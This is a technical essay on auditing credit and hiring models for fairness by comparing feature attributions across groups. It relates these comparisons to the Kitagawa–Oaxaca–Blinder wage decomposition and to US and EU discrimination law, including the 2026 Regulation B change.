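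In another experiment on German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard trained a network with the CEC penalty but without the equalized-odds penalty. The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.2615 to exactly zero, probably because the network classified every borrower as a good risk. In German Credit, 70% of borrowers are good risks, so a model that does this has no gap between the groups and an F1 of 2 × 0.7/1.7 = 0.8235, the same as the network's. Popoola and Sheppard suggest instead that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fair outcomes, though they also observe that strong CEC penalties push the model towards near-constant predictions.

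They also argue that methods for fair outcomes can make hidden bias worse. The method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group scored 0.601 on the synthetic data, twice the ordinary network's score. As in the GCIG experiments, the thresholds cannot have caused the difference. The method's F1 was only 0.501, against 0.937 for the ordinary network, which suggests that its underlying model was different and much worse.

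None of the experiments compares shared with group-specific reference points. Popoola and Sheppard could have scored the same trained networks with both, and added a synthetic lender with known unequal weights to test which version detected the inequality. The case for the shared reference point therefore rests on the algebra, which is sound for the baseline term.

### The advantaged group as everyone's reference

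A shared reference point can be based on one group's values instead of an average. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026), Jay Barach describes an audit that uses the advantaged group's values of the protected attributes and their proxies as everyone's reference. The audit rescores each candidate with those values and measures how much the score shifts. If the shift changes the decision, the audit flags the case for human review.

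Barach's argument against using the population mean fails, as explained earlier, because a feature with no weight produces no shift from any reference. In a linear model, the choice of shared reference point also doesn't affect comparisons between groups. Barach writes each shift as the sum of w × (value − reference value) over the protected features, so subtracting one group's average shift from the other's cancels the reference values.

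The choice of reference point does matter for individual candidates. Suppose a hiring model deducts 12 points from women, half the candidates are women, and the pass mark is 60. With men as the reference, a woman who scored 50 has a recalculated score of 62, so the audit flags her rejection. With the mean as the reference, sex is set halfway between male and female, her recalculated score is 56, and the audit misses the case. It also flags a man who scored 62, because his recalculated score is 56 too. Using the advantaged group as the reference shows whether a rejected woman would have passed as a man, which is much more useful than comparing her with a candidate who is half male and half female.

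Rescoring also avoids having to divide an interaction. For the lender with weights of 1 and 0.8, applicant B scores 48 and would score 60 as a member of A's group. The shift of −12 includes the full effect of the unequal weight on B's score.

The drawback is that the audit treats the advantaged group's standard as correct, so it does not flag the man who scored 62, although he would have failed by the standard applied to women. It also requires knowing which value of each attribute is the advantaged one, and results on the Adult dataset suggest that this is not always clear. For a model trained on it, Barach found an average shift of −7.95 points for women and +7.49 for men. Replacing a man's sex with "male" changes nothing, so the men's shift must come from race or age, the other two protected attributes. The shift is positive, so the reference values must have lowered men's scores on average.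 One possible reason is that Barach treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, in line with US employment law, while a model that predicts income may give older people higher scores. On COMPAS, where race was the only protected attribute, the advantaged group's shift was 0.00, as intended.

The audit was very good at identifying decisions that protected attributes had changed, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.963 on Adult. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because Barach defines a changed decision by the same rescoring that produces the shift. The experiment does show that the size of the shift is a better guide than protected features' share of a candidate's attributions, which scored 0.265, worse than guessing.

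Reversing every flagged decision in the Adult dataset raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449, well below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes, and calls this proxy leakage. The gap could equally be an input term, if the men and women in the data differ in qualifications that an employer may lawfully consider. The audit holds those features fixed, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

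## The same separation in the study of wage gaps

Labour economists have the same difficulty with wages that Barach had with selection rates. Men may earn more because they have more experience, or because employers pay them more for each year of it. Demographers have a similar difficulty with death rates, which can be high because a population is old or because the risk of dying is higher at every age.

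In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two populations' rates into these two parts. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, used regression to do the same for average wages, as did the economist Alan Blinder the same year. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, report that neither economist knew of Kitagawa's work. They show that her method is a special case of the regression method in which the outcome is yes-or-no and the characteristics are categorical. Many recent papers therefore call the method the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

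### Composition and structure

Suppose again that A's group earns $50,000 on average and B's group $55,000, and that a lender gives A's group 1 point per thousand dollars and B's group 0.8. The average scores are 50 and 44, so A's group is 6 points ahead although B's group earns more.

To separate the two causes, ask what B's group would score under A's formula. The answer is 55. Subtracting this number and adding it back splits the gap:

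50 − 44 = (50 − 55) + (55 − 44)
6 = −5 + 11

The −5 is the composition effect, the part of the gap that comes from the groups' different characteristics. It is measured by applying the same formula to both groups. The 11 is the structure effect, the part that comes from different returns to the same characteristics, and is found by changing the formula while keeping the people the same. Many papers call these the explained and unexplained parts.

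In general, let the two formulas be a₀ + w₀x and a₁ + w₁x, where a₀ and a₁ are constants that everyone in the group receives. With average incomes b₀ and b₁,

gap = w₀(b₀ − b₁) + [(a₀ − a₁) + (w₀ − w₁)b₁]

The composition effect, w₀(b₀ − b₁), is the baseline term from the first income example with its sign reversed. The term was +5 in that example because a lower reference point raises an applicant's attribution, and it is −5 here because a lower average income reduces a group's average score.

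Attributions measured from each group's own average show neither effect, because they average zero in both groups.

A labour economist has to estimate the wage formulas from data, so any relevant characteristic missing from the data, such as the quality of someone's previous experience, can end up in the structure effect. An auditor of a scoring model avoids this problem because they can run the model on any record and see every input it uses. If the model is group-blind, it applies the same formula to both groups, and the structure effect is exactly zero.

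### The index number problem

The calculation could equally have asked what A's group would score under B's formula, which is 40. Then

50 − 44 = (40 − 44) + (50 − 40)
6 = −4 + 10

The gap is the same, but each part has changed by a point. Economists call this the index number problem, after a similar problem in price statistics, where the measured rise in prices depends on whether the shopping basket comes from the earlier year or the later one. The discrepancy equals the difference in slopes times the difference in averages, here 0.2 × 5 = 1. Kitagawa also proposed a version that reports this product separately, as an interaction. For the lender, it gives −4 for composition, 11 for structure and −1 for the interaction.

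Choosing a formula for the composition effect is the same as choosing a shared reference point. The table uses each group's own formula to explain that group's scores, with the same income as the reference point for everyone.

| Shared reference income | Base values, A and B | Gap in base values | Average attributions, A and B | Gap in average attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (average of A's group) | 50 and 40 | 10 | 0 and 4 | −4 |
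| 52.5 (halfway) | 52.5 and 42 | 10.5 | −2.5 and 2 | −4.5 |
| 55 (average of B's group) | 55 and 44 | 11 | −5 and 0 | −5 |

The gap in base values is the structure effect, and the gap in average attributions is the composition effect. When attributions are measured from the average of A's group, they average zero in that group, so the composition effect comes only from the attributions in B's group. This gives the decomposition that uses B's slope to calculate the composition effect.

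With SHAP, this also works for nonlinear models. If the background sample for everyone is all of A's group, the base values are that group's average scores under the two formulas, and their difference is the structure effect. By completeness, the rest of the gap appears in the attributions, summed over the features and averaged within each group. Using all of B's group instead gives the other decomposition.

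Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that Shapley values and similar methods explain a single fitted model and so can't, by themselves, separate the effect of two populations' characteristics from the effect of their formulas. That is true of attributions alone; recovering the two effects requires two formulas, one background sample and the base values.

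Sometimes the right version depends on the question. If members of B's group want to know how many points they lose because of the lower slope, the calculation should use their own incomes, and the answer is 11. Quintero and colleagues see no such natural choice in their example of two hospitals with different death rates. An analyst can ask how either hospital would do with the other's patients, and neither question seems more important. They also found that published studies variously use men, women, or a combination of the two as the reference group, and that several report one version without giving a reason.

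### When the two answers have opposite signs

For the lender, composition favours B's group and structure favours A's in both versions. The choice between versions matters much more when it changes the sign. Quintero and colleagues construct an example with the blood pressure of two groups of patients. In group H, the average body mass index (BMI) is 25, and blood pressure is 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI. In group K, the average BMI is 27, and blood pressure is 100 + 1.4 × BMI. The average pressures are 135.4 for H and 137.8 for K, so H's average is 2.4 lower.

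| Formula used for the composition effect | Composition effect | Structure effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's | −2.0 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| K's | −2.8 | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The difference in structure, which might reflect better medical care, lowers blood pressure in H under H's formula but raises it under K's. Sampling error can't explain this disagreement, because the example uses the true averages and formulas.

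The two lines cross at a BMI of 26, between the two groups' averages. H's formula gives the higher blood pressure below that point, and K's does above it. Each version of the structure effect correctly measures the distance between the lines, one at a BMI of 27 and the other at 25. Neither formula is worse at every BMI, and a graph of both lines would show this better than either number.

The sign of the composition effect can change too. With one feature, this happens only if the feature raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. With several features, differences in the size of the slopes alone can be enough, because some features may contribute positively and others negatively, and the slopes affect which total is larger.

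To find out how often signs change in practice, Quintero and colleagues compared the hospital death rates of men and women in the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The characteristics were age, type of intensive-care unit and four measurements at admission: heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. They calculated both versions of the decomposition in 139 subsets of the patients, using five kinds of model. These included XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabPFN, a large neural network that its developers trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data.

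| Model | Subsets where either effect changed sign | Of these, significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

The totals overstate the problem somewhat. A change of sign counts as significant even if only one of the two estimates differs significantly from zero, so a clearly positive estimate paired with a slightly negative one is enough. The subsets also overlap heavily, since 100 of them are random samples of the same patients. Estimates from flexible models may change sign more often partly because these models' predictions are noisier when trained on a small group and applied to another.

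One significant change occurs in a subset of 816 patients with a moderately raised heart rate, among whom the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. The composition effect is 0.021 under the women's linear regression, meaning that men's characteristics at admission raise their death rate by 2.1 points. It is −0.007 under the men's regression, so the same characteristics appear to lower men's death rate slightly. Only the 0.021 is statistically significant. A doctor who saw only that estimate might look for reasons why men arrive in worse condition, but would have no reason to after seeing only the −0.007.

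The published coefficients show that age causes about half of the discrepancy. The men in this subset were 3.9 years older on average, and each year adds about 0.4 points to predicted mortality in the women's regression and nothing in the men's. Age very likely does affect men's survival in intensive care, so an imprecise estimate probably explains part of the reversal. XGBoost and TabPFN gave positive composition effects for these patients in both versions, so the conclusion depended on the model as well as the reference group.

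The problem persisted in larger samples when Quintero and colleagues repeated the exercise with US census data on 871,849 full-time workers. They compared groups by race, sex and place of birth within states and industries. With linear regression, at least one effect changed sign in 35 of 217 comparisons of income (11 of them significant at 5%) and in 60 of 183 comparisons of health insurance (33 significant). With a model built from decision trees, at least one effect changed sign in 29 of the income comparisons, so more complex models are not always less stable.

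They also prove that if every slope were equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, the composition effect would change sign in half of all cases. Real slopes are less random, because a factor that raises the risk of death for women usually raises it for men too. In the intensive-care data, the composition effect from linear regression changed sign in 11 of the 139 subsets.

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions. Someone comparing explanations would therefore calculate them once with A's group as everyone's background sample and once with B's.

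### Where each feature's zero lies

A lender or employer will usually want to know which features are responsible for a gap. The composition effect is easy to divide among the features in a linear model, where each feature contributes its slope times the difference between its group averages, but the structure effect is much harder to divide.

The structure effect has a part for the constants, a₀ − a₁, and a part for income, (w₀ − w₁)b₁. For the lender, these are 0 and 11. If the lender instead records income as the amount above $50,000, the scores stay the same when the formulas become 50 + 1.0 × (income − 50) for A's group and 40 + 0.8 × (income − 50) for B's. But the average income in B's group is now recorded as 5, so income's part of the structure effect falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the constants' part rises to 10. If the lender measures income from $60,000, income's part is −1 and the constants'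 part is 12.

The structure effect is 11 each time, and the composition effect remains −5. Jann's result about moving a variable's zero point, described earlier, generalizes this example. The difference between the constants is also the gap in base values at the chosen zero, so an economist who chooses a variable's zero also chooses a reference point.

*Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999) shows that categories such as industry or occupation have the same problem. A regression can't estimate both a constant and a separate effect for every industry. Researchers therefore omit one industry and use it as the reference point, so each coefficient measures how wages in an industry differ from wages in the omitted one. Oaxaca and Ransom found that changing the reference industry alters how much of the structure effect is attributed to the industries, but not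 their combined contribution to the composition effect.

Yun (2003), in *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, gives an example with three categories and a gap of 0.15 in the logarithm of wages. The composition effect is −0.12 and the structure effect is 0.27 whichever category the researcher omits, but the division of the 0.27 varies widely with that choice.

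| Omitted category | Categories' part of the structure effect | Constants' part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.53 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Average of the three | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

A researcher who omits category 1 would conclude that pay differences across industries account for more than the whole structure effect, while one who omits category 3 would conclude from the same wages that these differences narrow the gap.

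Yun averages the results over every possible omitted category, which requires only one regression. The answer no longer depends on which category the researcher omits, but it does depend on how the researcher defines the categories. Suppose the statistics office splits category 3 into two industries with identical pay. Nobody's wage changes, but each group's average coefficient now gives that pay more weight. As a result, the constants' part rises from 0.10 to 0.275, and the categories' part falls from 0.17 to about zero.

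An alternative is to weight the categories by their shares of people, calculated separately for each group. Yun rejects this because the categories then contribute nothing to either group's average wage. Their composition and structure effects must be equal and opposite, here −0.12 and 0.12, and the constants account for the entire wage gap of 0.15. Yun identified this flaw of group-specific reference points in wage decompositions more than twenty years before Popoola and Sheppard described it in model explanations.

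The fault can recur when researchers extend the decomposition to nonlinear models. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers as the intensive-care study, examines two standard ways of writing a model as a sum of simpler functions. It finds that both can attribute the effect of a difference in characteristics to a difference in the formulas.

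One of these methods, functional ANOVA, gives each feature a function that averages zero over some population. In the first income example, one formula applies to everyone. An analyst who centred income's function separately for each group would still get two functions 5 points apart, and would wrongly report a structure effect of 5 for income. The constants would contain an equal and opposite error.

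### Averaging over both orders

Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, avoids choosing a reference group by applying the Shapley rule to two changes, replacing B's formula with A's and replacing B's people with A's. For the lender, both orders start at 44 and end at 50:

- If the formula changes first, the average score rises from 44 to 55. Changing the people then lowers it to 50.
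- If the people change first, the average falls from 44 to 40. Changing the formula then raises it to 50.

Changing the formula adds 11 in one order and 10 in the other, which average to a structure effect of 10.5. Changing the people adds −5 and −4 respectively, which average to a composition effect of −4.5. Both averages match the halfway row of the earlier table. For any model, a shared background sample that gives the two groups equal total weight produces the same split as averaging over the two orders. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's original formula already averaged the two groups in this way.

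Koh's method then divides the composition effect among the features, again using the Shapley rule. This requires scoring hybrid records that take some feature values from A's group and the rest from B's, and the result can depend on which records the analyst combines.

The earlier score multiplies income by years in the job, and the two groups have the same average income and the same average years. Half of each group earns $60,000 and half earns $40,000. In A's group, the higher earners have three years in the job and the lower earners have one. The reverse is true in B's group. The average score is therefore 110 in A's group and 90 in B's. If the analyst pairs people from the two groups who have the same income, switching incomes within a pair changes nothing, so the whole 20-point gap is attributed to years. If the analyst instead pairs people with the same number of years, the whole gap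 is attributed to income.

Koh chooses the pairing that makes the paired records as similar as possible overall, measuring each feature in standard deviations. This is called an optimal-transport problem. In the example, both pairings are equally close, and Koh's rule for ties mixes them evenly, so income and years get 10 points each. One reason to prefer the closest pairing is that if two groups have identical distributions, it matches each person with an identical one, so every hybrid record is a real one, whereas random pairing would create combinations of features that nobody has.

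The pairing affects only the division among features, and only when features interact. Koh proves that the total composition and structure effects are the same under any pairing. The method leaves the structure effect as a single number, which avoids the problem of zeros and omitted categories, but an auditor can't use that number to find which feature the model weights unequally.

Quintero and colleagues object to averaging the two versions because the average doesn't show whether they agree. In the blood-pressure example, the structure effects of −0.4 and +0.4 average to zero, as they would if the two groups had the same formula. At a BMI of 35, however, the formulas differ by 3.6. Quintero and colleagues also construct a case in which the total gap is 1 and the composition effect is 51 in one version and −49 in the other. The average is 1, which suggests that characteristics explain the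 whole gap, even though the two versions differ by 100 and have opposite signs.

They are also sceptical of replacing the two groups' slopes with a weighted average, or with slopes estimated from both groups' pooled data. Either method gives one answer, but someone still has to choose the weights or decide to pool the data.

The objection is sound but easy to address. Koh's calculation already produces the results for both orders, so an analyst can report them beside the average. The average is a fair summary if the two results have the same sign and similar sizes, but not if they have opposite signs.

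### Composition effects as forecasts

A composition effect needs further assumptions before it can serve as a forecast of how much a gap would shrink if the groups had the same characteristics. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) explain why in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*. They studied the wages of Black and white men in a US survey that began in 1979. By their early forties, the Black men earned about a third less per hour, a gap of 0.41 in the logarithm of wages. An earlier analysis had found that differences in teenage test scores accounted for 72% of the gap. But family circumstances in childhood affect both test scores and later wages, so some of the apparent effect of the scores might be due to those circumstances.

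Jackson and VanderWeele adjusted for childhood circumstances without assuming that these would also become equal. They estimated that equalising test scores alone would remove 66% of the gap, equalising childhood circumstances alone would remove 26%, and equalising both would remove 74%. The estimate for test scores is too imprecise to distinguish 66% from 72%, and it assumes that the analysis includes every common cause of test scores and wages.

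Part of this difficulty disappears for a scoring model, because anyone with access to the model can change the incomes in a set of records and see how the scores respond. But people whose incomes rise may also repay debts, move house or build up a longer credit history, and the model may use all of these. The composition effect for income describes only how the model responds to different incomes, so a forecast of the groups' future scores would also need to account for changes in those other inputs.

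## When a difference in distributions is itself a sign of unfairness

A composition effect measures how much of a gap in scores comes from differences between the groups' records, but it doesn't explain why the records differ. In the income example, A's group averages $50,000 and B's group $55,000, so a lender that gives everyone one point per thousand dollars scores A's group 5 points lower on average. The records could differ because employers have underpaid A's group for years, because the lender's data leaves out some of the group's earnings, such as cash tips, or because A's group is younger, and the attributions would be the same in each case.

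The lender should respond differently in each case. If the data leave out earnings, the lender underestimates how well A's group can repay, and better records would solve the problem. If employers underpaid the group, the lender's estimate may be accurate, because lower pay does make a loan harder to repay, but the score then lets a past injustice affect the loan decision. If the group is younger, there may be no injustice to correct. So an auditor who has removed the baseline term and found equal weights has ruled out only one kind of unfairness.

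### A simulation with known errors

The SHAP tutorial uses simulated data, so we can check attributions against known causes. Each simulated borrower has four hidden traits: income stability, income amount, spending restraint, and consistency. The simulation multiplies these together and assigns defaults to the 40% of borrowers with the lowest product. Sex has no effect on true risk. Job history, reported income, credit inquiries, and late payments give the model only imperfect information about the traits.

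The tutorial then introduces errors that affect only women and divides the gap between women's and men's average predicted risk among the features. Every scenario uses one background sample drawn from both sexes, so no gap contains a baseline term.

| Scenario | Change to the simulation | Women's average predicted risk | Features with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Same as men's | None |
| B | Understates women's incomes | Higher | Reported income |
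| C | Understates women's late payments | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Omits some of women's defaults from the training data | Same | None |
| E | As D, with a purchase score correlated with sex as an extra input | Lower | Purchase score |
| F | As E, and understates women's job history | Same | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |
| G | As F, with sex as an extra input | Lower | Sex and job history, in opposite directions |

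In scenarios B and C, the chart correctly shows which feature contains the errors. The model applies one formula to everyone, and sex is not one of its inputs, so a test for unequal weighting would find nothing wrong. Yet in scenario B, a woman gets a higher predicted risk, on average, than a man who is just as likely to repay.

The chart doesn't show the error in Scenario D. The training data record defaults for 30% of women instead of 40%, but none of the four inputs is correlated with sex, so the model can't underestimate risk for women alone. It learns from an average default rate of 35% and underestimates everyone's risk. The lack of a gap is therefore not evidence that the training data are sound.

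The purchase score in scenario E measures how much someone buys from an invented brand, which is unrelated to repaying loans. But it tends to be higher for women, and guessing borrowers' sex from it would be right about 73% of the time. The model uses it to reproduce the missing defaults. The chart correctly identifies the purchase score as the feature through which the error reaches the model's scores, but the purchase data are accurate, so correcting them would not help.

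In scenario F the two errors roughly cancel, so a test of average outcomes finds no gap, but the attributions show both errors. According to the tutorial, women who have not shopped at the brand still get worse scores than they should, because the understated job history counts against them and the purchase score does not make up for it.

### Adding sex as an input

Scenario G is meant to separate errors in the training data from errors in the inputs. When sex is added as an input, the gap for the purchase score moves entirely to sex, while the gap for job history stays where it was. The tutorial concludes that the first gap came from the missing defaults and the second from the understated job histories.

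That is right for this simulation, but the method can fail elsewhere. Suppose a score should equal a person's true income in thousands of dollars, women and men earn the same, and the records understate every woman's income by $15,000. A regression on recorded income and sex gives one point per thousand dollars and adds 15 points for women, which corrects the error. With a shared reference point, women's average attribution is 15 points lower than men's for income and 15 points higher for sex. By the tutorial's reasoning, the 15 points for sex would indicate faulty outcomes in the training data, even though the outcomes are correct. The gap for sex in scenario G probably also includes some of this compensation, because the model can use sex to offset the understated job histories.

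As the tutorial warns, the attributions also can't show whether women's recorded incomes are wrong or really are lower. Its code has an option for a real income difference, but none of the seven scenarios uses it. If one did, women would also have fewer credit inquiries, because inquiries in the simulation rise with true income. The chart would then probably show a second gap, for inquiries. An auditor could use that gap to distinguish the two cases only by knowing how income affects inquiries, which requires evidence from outside the model.

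Equal average scores are also limited evidence of fairness when the groups really differ. If women and men default at different rates, even a model that predicts every default correctly will give them different average risks.

### Dividing a gap in outcomes among the features

The tutorial measures demographic parity, the requirement that a model's output not depend on group. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, introduced a Shapley method for dividing violations of this requirement among a model's features. They multiply each person's output by 1/p if the person belongs to one group and by −1/p if the person belongs to the other, where p is the group's share of the population. Averaged over everyone, the Shapley values then reduce to

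contribution of a feature = its average attribution in one group − its average attribution in the other

These are the bars in the SHAP tutorial, and they add up to the gap in average output because both groups share one background distribution.

The method identifies which features produce the difference in outcomes, and by design it includes differences in the groups' data. An auditor checking whether the model treats A and B alike should exclude the 5 points that come from the groups' average incomes, but would need them to measure how the use of income affects the two groups.

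Begley and colleagues also show why checking only the attribution for sex is not enough. They trained a model on the Adult dataset, then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex. The attribution for sex fell to zero, but the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of the test data, and the gap between the sexes only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions for marital status and family relationship had risen. The sum of the contributions shows that the problem had hardly changed, but someone who checked only the attribution for sex would think the retraining had solved it.

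This result also means that a feature's contribution does not predict the effect of removing the feature, because a retrained model can recover the same information from other columns.

In another experiment, Begley and colleagues trained a correction that made the outcomes nearly equal. In the corrected model, sex and family relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features. The model therefore used people's sex to produce similar outcomes for women and men. An auditor who cares about equal weighting might object to the corrected model more than to the original.

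Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, calculate each group's contribution to an overall measure such as the acceptance rate, then divide that contribution among the features. They also provide a statistical test of whether a feature contributes significantly to the gap between groups. They argue that keeping the groups separate is useful because two features can widen a gap in different ways. If income raises acceptance for both sexes but more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both worse off. If marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its role makes women better off.

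Whether a feature appears to help both groups, or to help one and hurt the other, depends on the reference point used for the attributions. In the income example, the groups' average attributions are 50 and 55 measured from zero, so income appears to help both groups. Measured from $52,500, they are −2.5 and 2.5, so income appears to hurt one group and help the other. The gap is 5 points in both cases. To find out who would gain from a lower weight on income, an analyst has to rescore the applicants and decide whether the lender would also change its pass mark.

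The two methods can also lead to different conclusions about the same data. On the Adult census dataset, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that age and working hours penalise women, while marital status penalises men. But Begley and colleagues found that marital status contributed heavily to the gap in men's favour. The studies used different models and may treat absent features differently, so the sign of a contribution can depend on the analyst's choices.

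### Guessing the group from the explanation

A stricter approach compares everyone's attributions, not just the averages. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) say that a model achieves equal treatment if its explanations are statistically independent of group. To test this, they train a second model to predict each person's group from the attributions, leaving out any attribution for group itself. The first model passes if the second does no better than chance (an area under the ROC curve of 0.5). This is close to the equalized explainability criterion discussed earlier.

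The test doesn't need true outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) presents this as an advantage for models already in use. A lender can run the test on new applicants straight away, but would have to wait for loans to mature before calculating equalized odds.

Mougan and colleagues prove that the attribution for group is enough when the model is linear and its features are independent. They also give a counterexample with dependent features. A feature x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. People with −1 or 1 belong to one group, and people with −2 or 2 belong to the other. The model's score is x.

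The marginal Shapley value of group is zero for everyone, because the model doesn't use group. The conditional value is also zero, because x averages zero in both groups, so knowing someone's group doesn't change their expected score. But if the pass mark is 1.5, nobody in the first group passes, while half of the second group does. An auditor who looked only at the attribution for group would miss this difference with either value.

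When everyone has the same base value, equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity. Attributions add up to the difference between the score and the base value (completeness), so if the attributions are independent of group, the scores are too. This no longer holds with group-specific reference points, because the base value can differ between groups. For example, two groups whose incomes have the same spread around averages of $50,000 and $55,000 would have identical sets of attributions, but their scores would still differ by 5 points on average.

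Equal outcomes do not imply equal treatment, however. Mougan and colleagues show this with an example that contains the same mistake with reference points. The model adds two features. The first averages 2 and the second −2 in one group, and these averages are swapped in the other, so the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Each feature averages zero over the whole population. From that shared reference point, the first feature's average attribution is 2 in one group and −2 in the other, so one can clearly tell the groups apart from the explanations.

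Mougan and colleagues instead subtract each group's own mean, which makes all these averages zero. They still find a difference, but only because one feature follows a bell curve and the other is spread evenly between two limits. If both features had followed bell curves with the same spread, they would have found equal treatment. Their conclusion is right, but the correct calculation gives a much larger difference.

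The example also shows that "equal treatment" is a misleading name. The model applies one formula to everyone and fails the criterion because the groups' data differ. A lender can also satisfy the criterion while using a different formula for each group. Suppose half of one group earns $42,000 and half earns $58,000, while half of the other earns $38,000 and half earns $62,000. If the lender gives the first group one point per thousand dollars and the second two thirds of a point, the attributions from a shared reference of $50,000 are −8 and 8 in both groups, so the explanations are independent of group even though the weights are unequal.

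The test establishes whether the features that the model uses contribute differently across groups. It is more informative than comparing the data alone, because features that the model ignores do not affect the result.

Mougan and colleagues criticise demographic parity because it may force a model to prefer members of one group when the groups' prospects differ. The same objection applies to their criterion, because any model that meets it also meets demographic parity. A lender whose applicants' incomes differ by group can generally meet the criterion only by dropping income as a predictor or by making it count differently for different groups.

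### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has separate names for these two kinds of unfairness. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

For almost fifty years from 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, referred to an "effects test", under which a lender's practice could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

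The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abolished this test in a final rule published on April 22, 2026. In the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reasons that the act's text does not mention disparate impact and lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. Earlier regulators had inferred the test from congressional reports. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows the test.

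The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disputes the CFPB's reading in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that Congress modelled the act on employment law that already recognised disparate impact, and left the effects test alone when it later amended the act. The center also quotes an exception in the new commentary on the rule, under which a neutral criterion can still be unlawful if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

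The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and was still in force in early December. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May, but according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, according to the blog. On October 29, Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed in Massachusetts.

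Other federal agencies have also moved away from disparate impact. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August. But borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court recognised these claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. NCLC adds that state laws may cover other loans, and names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September that California's legislature had passed a bill to step up the state's enforcement.

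EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) equates these with disparate treatment and disparate impact, which is close enough for interpreting attributions. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, for example, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

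The parts of an attribution gap bear on these legal categories differently:

| Part of the gap | Example | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal weighting | The lender gives one group 1 point per thousand dollars and the other 0.8 | Disparate treatment, direct discrimination |
| Difference in the groups' data, from a shared reference point | One formula, with average incomes of $50,000 and $55,000 | Disparate impact, indirect discrimination |
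| Baseline term in a comparison of two people | The 5 points that come from measuring A and B from different averages | Neither |

Unequal weighting is the strongest evidence of disparate treatment when the lender uses the applicant's group to choose the weights. If the weights vary by postcode instead, a US court applying the new rule would ask whether someone intended the postcode to stand in for race, which attributions can't show. The purchase score in scenario E similarly stands in for sex, but the model learned this from faulty training data without anyone intending it, so the new rule would probably not prohibit it. Under the old effects test, the lender would have had to justify the score once an applicant had shown that it harmed one sex.

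A difference in the groups' data is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. Parity-gap attribution can help locate the feature responsible, but the lender may have a good reason for using that feature. Finding out whether a less harmful alternative exists requires training other models and comparing their accuracy and outcomes. On the Adult dataset, Begley and colleagues found that reducing the gap between the sexes from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the method.

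The two legal standards can also conflict. The regression that added 15 points for women corrected for an error in the income records, but a lender that used it would score women and men with identical records differently because of their sex, which is disparate treatment. A lender that ignored sex would avoid this but would still underestimate women's ability to repay. Correcting the income records would remove the error without using sex in the score.

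## When a comparison of explanations can be read as a fairness test

Group-specific reference points are the right choice for explaining how someone differs from other members of their own group. AWS gives the example of explaining why a college rejected an applicant by comparing them with applicants from a similar demographic background. The reference point can have the applicant's own values for demographic attributes and anything else the applicant can't act on. Those features then get an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only the remaining features.

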